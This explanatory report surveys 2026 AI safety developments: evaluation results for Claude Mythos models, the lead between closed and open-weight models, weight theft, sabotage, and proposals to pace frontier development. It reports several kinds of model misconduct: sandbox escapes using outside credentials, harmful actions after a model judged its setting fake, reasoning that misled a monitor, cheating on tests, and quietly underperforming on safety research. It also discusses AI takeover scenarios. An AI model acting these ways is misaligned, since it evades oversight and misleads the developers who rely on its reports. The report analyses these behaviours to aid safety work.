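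The next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it was less likely to escape in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, another recent model. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

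### Models that suspect a test

These results are less reassuring if a model recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that the model expressed such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and said that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

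The distortion could be large. Suppose a model never breaks the rules when it suspects a test, but does so half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test scenarios and 20 percent of its real work, it will break the rules in 2 percent of the test scenarios and 40 percent of the real work. Nothing indicates that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but a low score can't rule it out.

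The distortion depends on whether the model can tell tests from real work. A model that suspects a test as often during real work as during tests cannot save its bad behaviour for real work. The summer's incidents suggest that models often confuse the two, since Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake. Thinking that the targets are imaginary gives a model an excuse to attack them. If these models would have held back in a real situation, the test overstated the danger. AISI's 96 percent refers to suspicion of an alignment evaluation, which seems more likely to improve behaviour, because a model that thinks researchers are judging its conduct has a reason to behave well.

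Yudkowsky's objection would still apply if models never suspected they were being tested, because none of the agents in these incidents could have defeated humanity. Real progress would produce a fall like the one from 39 to 3.1 percent, but so would a system that had learned to wait, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

There is little sign of such patience so far. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, and they apparently had no plan beyond getting a better test score. Some of Anthropic's findings are more worrying. Mythos 5 was readier to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its reasoning also misled an AI monitor, which flagged about 1 percent of its actions during the incident when it could see the reasoning, and about half when researchers showed it only the actions and their results.

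### Evidence that would help to decide

Evaluators can compare how a model behaves in runs where it suspects a test and in runs where it doesn't. If it behaves equally well in both, its good scores are more likely to carry over to real work. But a model that is usually suspicious leaves few runs without suspicion to compare. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of 1,000 runs, only 40 would remain. Even if it broke no rules in those 40, its true rate of rule-breaking when it doesn't suspect a test could be 7 percent, since a model with that rate would still break none in 40 runs about one time in twenty. The model might also have suspected a test in some of the 40 without putting it into words, a problem that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had already described for Mythos 5.

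Records of ordinary use avoid part of this problem, but they are mixed so far. Anthropic says its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception or attempts to evade oversight. But IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the earlier Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared only in monitored use inside the company, after the first tests. If violations stay about as rare in real use as in tests over several generations of models, that would support the hopeful reading. Strong evidence against it would include models that behave well only when monitored, and more cases like OpenAI's later finding that a model had quietly done worse work on safety research.

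Developers could also try to predict how the next model will fail in kinds of situations they have never tested. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of the summer's incidents. It has since added tests for similar cases, but passing them will show only that it has fixed a known problem. Correct predictions about new situations would be better evidence that researchers understand why their models misbehave. That evidence would still come from systems that could not win a conflict with people. If the first system that could win one arrived after a sudden jump in capability, the evidence would be a poorer guide to its behavior.

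## How large the lead is and what it could buy, 2024 to 2026

A developer that pauses to test a system more thoroughly gives its rivals time to catch up. How long it can pause without falling behind depends on its lead, and at the end of 2026 the leads that outsiders can measure are short. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so neither company is clearly ahead on public evidence.

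### The gaps at the end of 2026

Claude and GPT are closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears or Moonshot improves this one.

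Other comparisons give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's findings since 2025, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

| Source | What it compares | How far open models are behind |
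|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

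The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities. Developers can train on published questions, or very similar ones, without meaning to cheat. In cybersecurity, the lead over open models may be narrowing, since AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The same gap in months can represent different amounts of ability. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, equal to 8 points on its index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the longer-run rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. Either the best closed models were improving unusually fast in early 2026, or a few large releases widened the gap in points.

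The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also put an upper limit on how far behind China can be. By Raschka's measure, the best publicly available Chinese model is at most about three months behind the best American one. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is further back, at 177 days behind the closed frontier. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

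All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's newest internal models scored well above its earlier trend, so the true gap between closed and open models may be longer than three months. One closed company could also be months ahead of the others without outsiders knowing.

### Three months at ten times the pace

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a rival that follows the same path, and AI then makes research ten times as fast for both. At the old rate of 14 index points a year, a three-month lead equaled 3.5 points. At the new rate, it would equal 35 points, which is 30 months of progress at the old pace and more than four times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chan and colleagues calculate that a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

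If the leader stops for three months to study its system, the rival covers the same 35 points and catches up. The leader's capability advantage has grown tenfold without giving it any more time for safety work. If the leader instead continued at half speed, the rival would take six months to catch up.

The result changes if only the leader has AI that speeds up research. A rival still working at the old pace would need 30 months to cover 35 points, so the leader could pause for more than two years. The length of a safe pause therefore depends on how soon the rival automates its own research, which might take a day if it could steal the leader's model.

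### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how a theft might happen. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its domestic competitors and about six months ahead of China. OpenBrain's security can stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees but not a determined government. Chinese intelligence agencies think they could copy the weights, a file of several terabytes, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one that they might not be able to steal.

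A stolen AI model is worth more than most stolen technology because it can also do research. In the scenario, the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-1 would make Chinese AI research almost 50 percent faster. A thief would still need computers to run the model. With a seventh of the leader's computing power, it could run about a seventh as many copies. The leader would soon be ahead again unless it had paused, in which case the thief would pass it almost at once.

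Theft therefore does the most damage to a developer that slows down for safety, and this is Christiano's main worry about security. He told Patel that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed using it, there was a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. He wants companies to pause further work on algorithms until they can protect both. The techniques may be harder to protect, because an employee can explain a good idea in a short conversation, whereas a guard can watch for terabytes of data leaving a building.

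A follower can distill a stronger model without breaking in, by collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. This is cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch. Published research helps followers in a similar way, as Bostrom pointed out in 2017. But a follower that depends on copying has trouble surpassing the model it copies. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, find this hopeful. If Chinese progress came mostly from leaked American models and methods, American companies could slow down early and lose almost nothing, because China would slow down too. But it is hard to know beforehand how much of a rival's progress is its own, and a company that guessed wrong would find out when the rival overtook it.

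More computing power should lengthen a lead, which is partly why the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet the two countries' best public models are only about three months apart. This could change once AI does most of the research, because the number of chips would then determine how many AI researchers a company could run. A rival that keeps up today with clever staff and borrowed ideas might quickly fall behind a company running seven times as many AI researchers.

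A company can also lengthen its lead by keeping its best models private, because rivals then can't distil the models' answers or learn from a released product what is possible. But regulators and independent researchers also see less, at the stage when their scrutiny would be most useful.

### The threat of sabotage

A long lead could also provoke an attack. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no major power would let another pursue superintelligence unopposed. If the front-runner succeeded and kept control, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either prospect would give rivals a reason to sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert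 tampering, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. The three called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already existed among the great powers.

If they are right, a developer cannot count on using all of its lead, because the further ahead it gets, the stronger the case for attacking it. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one during an intelligence explosion, and they want governments to work out in advance whether and how to deter one another.

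The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak partly because an intelligence explosion would begin inside ordinary data centres and be harder to see than a missile launch. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only narrow the company's speed-up to between 1.3 and 3 times. A foreign government relying on spies would know less, so it might attack over a false alarm or wait until an attack was useless.

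Sabotage might also achieve little. Destroying a fifth of the leader's computers would slow its research by roughly a fifth, and the model's weights would survive wherever the company kept a copy. A nuclear power might not believe a rival's threat to bomb its territory just to gain a few weeks. A rival three months behind has safer options, such as catching up or stealing the model.

Still, an attack could deter a project without stopping it permanently. Repeated cyberattacks that spoiled training runs could make a rushed attempt to build superintelligence look like a poor investment. The effect on safety is harder to predict. A government that feared sabotage might slow down openly to reassure its rivals, or move the work into secret and finish it as fast as possible.

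### Spending the lead on safety

Anthropic has already used one lead to protect other people. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this head start lasted about five months. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, then offered similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

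A five-month lead helps defenders only with weaknesses whose fixes reach people's computers within five months. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Anthropic gave up little to use its lead for defense, since it restricted one model without pausing development of the next.

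In *AI 2027*, the leading company, OpenBrain, faces a much harder choice. It finds evidence that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, while China is only a few months behind. It can keep using the model to stay ahead, or give up much of its lead to build something safer. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down and shuts off Agent-4, and people keep control, although a very small group of them ends up with enormous power. In the other, it keeps using Agent-4, and the AIs eventually kill everyone.

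The story shows how much depends on the size of the lead, though it can't show that either ending is likely. In a later variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind. If it shut down its best model for a month, one of them would take the lead, perhaps with a model that had the same fault. The close finish between Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 looks more like this variant than the original.

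Greenblatt has written plans for different levels of political will, including one for a company that acts alone and is months ahead of its rivals. He and Larsen have since worked out how that company should use its lead. They advise it to continue development until its AIs can take over both AI research and safety research, and only then to pause. A month's pause would achieve the most at that point, because the AIs could do much of the safety work and researchers would be studying a system close to the dangerous ones. They also advise the company to save some of its lead so that the AIs have time to build their successors carefully.

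The advice is risky because waiting until late means running more capable systems under safeguards that may fail, and a company could pass the stopping point without noticing. Greenblatt and Larsen accept that risk because they think an early pause would end before the most useful work could begin. Even so, they think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome for a company with so little time. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down by itself to reduce the risk. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) likewise doubt that one company could credibly slow down alone, so interest has turned to agreements between developers.

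### Having AI do the alignment research

A short pause would be worth much more if AI could do the safety work. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, a three-month pause would yield 30 months' worth. But people would want to check the results, and they would work no faster than before. If a tenth of the work still had to be done at human speed, three months would yield about 16 months of research, and if half did, less than six.

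Christiano described this to Patel as more or less the current plan. Better grading and fixes for cheating should keep the next few generations of models in line, but he thinks no existing approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

Anthropic tested a small part of this plan in April 2026 with an automated researcher that worked on weak-to-strong training. This method, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, imitates the problem of supervising an AI that is smarter than its supervisors. A weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, and researchers measure how much of the stronger model's ability the training brings out. Suppose the weak model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80 percent if trained on correct labels. If the strong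 model reaches 75 percent with the weak model's labels, the method has closed three-quarters of the gap.

Anthropic had AI agents look for better methods, and Chan and colleagues report that the agents, working autonomously, produced better solutions to the problem than human experts did. This is real progress on a safety question, and it supports Christiano's view that AI can speed up alignment research as well as capabilities research. But the question is unusually well suited to this approach. The researchers know the correct answers and only hide them from the strong model, so a computer can score each idea and the agents can try a great many. Nobody will know the correct answers for a superintelligence, and a method that scores well might do so because of a quirk of the test.

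The plan also needs AIs that do their best on safety work, and people who can tell when they don't. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. Suppose a model had ethical doubts about a piece of safety research, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. If it refused openly, the researchers could find another way, but if it did poor work without admitting it, the result would look like an honest attempt at a hard problem.

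Developers could test whether a model deliberately underperforms on safety research by giving it the same coding tasks under two descriptions. If it finished 80 out of 100 when told they were capabilities research, but only 50 when told they were safety research, that would be strong evidence that it does.

This fault could hurt a leader in the middle of a pause more than slow progress would. If its AIs held back on safety work while doing capabilities work well, the leader might wrongly conclude that a promising method had failed, or overestimate how hard a safety problem was, and use up its lead on something else. Comparing an AI's results on two descriptions of a task exposes the problem only if developers can grade those results. They can't do this for much of the most important alignment research, such as judging whether a new training method will still work on a far more capable system.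 They would have to rely on experts reading the work closely, and a three-month pause leaves little time for that.

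## Coordinated slowing by the leading developers, 2023 to 2026

A leading company that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead allows, and could gain more if its rivals slowed down too. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did.

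By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown, but he still thought one would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so experiments on them would have revealed little about how to control stronger systems. He thought an extra year or two would be far more useful in 2026, and could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability.

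This argument is good for alignment experiments but weaker for institutions. Governments could have begun in 2023 to work out how to monitor data centres or verify an agreement, and neither task requires a capable model. Three years later, many of the industry's staff pointed out that the tools for a slowdown still did not exist.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. It had 1,134 signatures when it came out on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had 1,171. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

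The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

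The request was modest, which helps explain why people from competing companies could agree on it. It left open when to use the tools and who would decide. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. Two developments had persuaded him that preventing harm was no longer enough without slower progress. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not propose to stop training models. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

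1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, while keeping export controls in place.

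Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other two steps depend on it, because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. Evaluators could make it harder for a company to cut its precautions in secret, as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model are tempted to do.

The second step also faces a legal obstacle. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers may then pay more for worse products. If the leading AI companies agreed to hold back better models for three months, they could look like a cartel even if safety was their only motive. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid much of this problem, since each company would be obeying the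 government instead of making a deal with competitors.

### From public agreement to the White House accord

Other executives responded within hours. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, however, had come out against a slowdown two days earlier.

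President Trump rejected the proposal because he thought it would give China an advantage. On September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). Grech notes that neither Altman nor Musk publicly defended the proposal over the next three days.

On September 29 Trump and six companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys leading models is to set up four layers of control:

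1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

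The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although it acknowledges that legislation might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

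The accord partly accomplishes Amodei's first step, but a company could set up all four layers and still improve its models as fast as it can. Better controls should make incidents like the Hugging Face attack less likely, but they would not stop a careful company from falling behind a faster one.

### Five principles for a law

On November 30 Amodei turned from voluntary agreement to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He proposes a federal law based on five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

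1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a leading model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test each model, and the government can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Every leading company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company has to wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
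5. The government blocks the training or deployment of models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three principles would cover models that a company uses only internally. Chan and colleagues warned that a company could automate much of its research before outsiders knew. A law that applied only at release might therefore not cover a system until after it had helped to build its successor.

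Amodei wants the law to set a minimum standard, so that states could go further. He also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points.

### The speed limit on AI research

The fourth principle is the newest and the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. Companies have long used AI for routine parts of AI research, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, an AI could build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and considers it dangerous for any company to attempt. He suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

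Research continues during the wait, but with the older model. Suppose that model makes research twice as fast as it would be with people alone, and the new one would make it four times as fast. In 60 days the company does 120 days of human-pace research instead of 240. It then needs 30 days with the new model to make up the difference, so the 60-day wait delays it by 30 days. If the new model made research 20 times as fast, the same wait would delay it by 54 days. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when the feedback loop is strongest. It also sets a minimum length for each trip around the loop. Toby Ord showed that growth can become infinite in finite time only if generations shrink without limit, which this minimum prevents.

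The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with its own model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are very uncertain and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

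If the proposed rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could divide one large improvement into several small ones and never have to wait. The purpose of research can also be hard to classify. Anthropic's version of the rule allows safety work with a new model immediately, but a better method for stopping a model from cheating at its tasks would also make the next model more capable. Evaluators would need to see what each model was working on and judge many borderline cases.

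The fifth principle depends even more on judgement, since somebody has to decide whether safety has kept up with capability. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but thinks contested decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety argument. If AIs did nearly all the research, halving the computing power for both their thinking and their experiments would roughly halve the output. But as software improved, the same chips could run more AI researchers, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

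### What Anthropic has done alone

Amodei also announced measures that Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports the main ones:

- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at improving future ones.
- It has put off the main training of its next models by six weeks or more. The training was due to start in November and will now begin in January at the earliest, which gives the company time to protect the models' weights better and improve their alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.
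- It has paused the general release of new leading models until it can detect misuse better.
- Dozens of its technical staff have switched from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others are now doing the same.

Parekh notes that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links this gap to investor pressure. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout takeoff, it would reach fully automated AI research about two weeks later than otherwise.

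Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two assessments differ so much because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can find better methods while it waits and use them in the training run. Delaying one stage of development may therefore matter commercially but do little to slow the feedback loop. The delay can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to make its weights harder to steal.

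These measures go beyond what Anthropic had promised to do alone. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind. In the 2026 revision, it promises to delay development if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This fits the view that only a leader can slow down without handing the lead to a less careful developer. Stephen Downes, commenting on Amodei's first essay, cites Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one company would only change who was in front.

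However, the policy offers the least protection in a close race. When two companies are level, each can honestly say that it is not ahead, and neither has to slow down. OpenAI's Charter has a similar problem when projects are equally close to AGI. Laws or agreements that bind every leading developer do not require anyone to decide who is ahead.

Amodei hopes to improve safety across the industry partly through a "race to the top", in which good safety practices help a company attract staff and customers and so push other companies to copy them. He says this strategy works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and points out that a company could set a good example from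 second place.

### Self-regulation and its critics

Dave Karpf rejects the idea that the industry should decide how to restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf argues that every proposal in the first essay benefits Anthropic, partly because the company already does much of the testing that its rivals would have to adopt. He also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they hinder it.

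Anthropic went public in November and announced its delays less than two weeks later. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to Parekh. This suggests that the measures cost the company less than one might expect, or that investors were reassured to see it take the risks seriously. In either case, the rise does not show that Anthropic would accept a delay that seriously threatened its business.

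Karpf's most specific objection is to embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also sees a problem with pay. If Anthropic offers even junior staff about $400,000 a year and an evaluator doing similar work earns a fifth of that, the evaluator will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to act as a check on its client Enron before Enron collapsed.

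METR's assessment supports part of this criticism, because Anthropic could redact so much of the evidence. But it also shows that evaluators with little power can be useful, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how fast the company's research was accelerating. Part 2 answers Karpf better than the first essay did, because it would require evaluators by law and let the government block a model. The evaluators' independence will depend on who pays and appoints them and whether they can publish their findings over a company's objections. These questions remain open, and Karpf has good reason not to want AI companies to settle them.

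### Christiano's pause on algorithms

Paul Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep the results secret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano expects the security work to take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12 months. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms.

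His worry about theft could persuade even someone who cares mainly about beating China. A company that delays new discoveries until it can protect them loses some speed but ends up with a more reliable lead.

The proposal would also need coordination, because a company that paused alone could fall behind a domestic competitor that didn't. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he admits that few people share his view. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so an agreement between only those two companies would leave at least one strong rival free to continue.

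### How long a slowdown would have to last

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. One possible deal is Plan A, from the group's *AI 2040*. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government was determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

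The proposals differ in what they would limit and who would have to agree.

| Proposal | What developers would stop or limit | For how long | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least 6 months | All AI developers |
| Anthropic's own rule | Using a new leading model to improve the next | 14 days | Anthropic |
| Amodei's speed limit | The same | 60 to 90 days at first | US Congress |
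| Christiano | Improving training algorithms | Perhaps 6 to 12 months | Leading developers |
| Lifland | AI research | Many years, at a reduced pace after an initial pause | The United States and China |

The main disagreement behind the table is over how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, slower progress in the United States might provide much of that time. If it takes many years, no American lead is long enough, and a deal with China is necessary.

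Even Amodei's speed limit might use up much of the American lead over China. According to Parekh, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would leave some margin. But the best public Chinese model is only about three months behind the best American one. If that is closer to the true gap, the same delay could erase the American lead, unless a shortage of chips slowed Chinese companies once AI did most of the research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips.

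Export controls may make his third step harder, because they are meant to keep China behind while diplomats ask it to cooperate. They could also give China a reason to bargain if it expected to lose an unrestricted race. Amodei welcomes a planned hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents as a first, limited form of cooperation. A hotline needs far less trust than an agreement to slow down, because neither side gives up any capability by using it.

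Verification would be much harder between governments than between American companies. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was imprecise even though the company cooperated, so foreign inspectors could hardly enforce an exact limit on progress. An agreement on how many chips each country used for AI research would be easier to check, though secret data centres and better algorithms could still undermine it.

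Lifland's plan has a problem in its first step. If the United States paused before negotiating, China could catch up by prolonging the talks. A short pause with a fixed end date would limit that risk but send a weaker signal. The United States could instead offer to pause when China did, which would protect its lead but might mean that neither country ever paused.

A long pause could also make the arrival of AGI more sudden. If developers stopped training for two years but chip production kept pace with the usual fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs, the first run after the pause could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. Developers would have had two more years to study the older systems, but no intermediate systems to learn from. An agreement could reduce this problem by also limiting the supply of chips, or by requiring developers to resume in small steps and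 test each new system before training a larger one.
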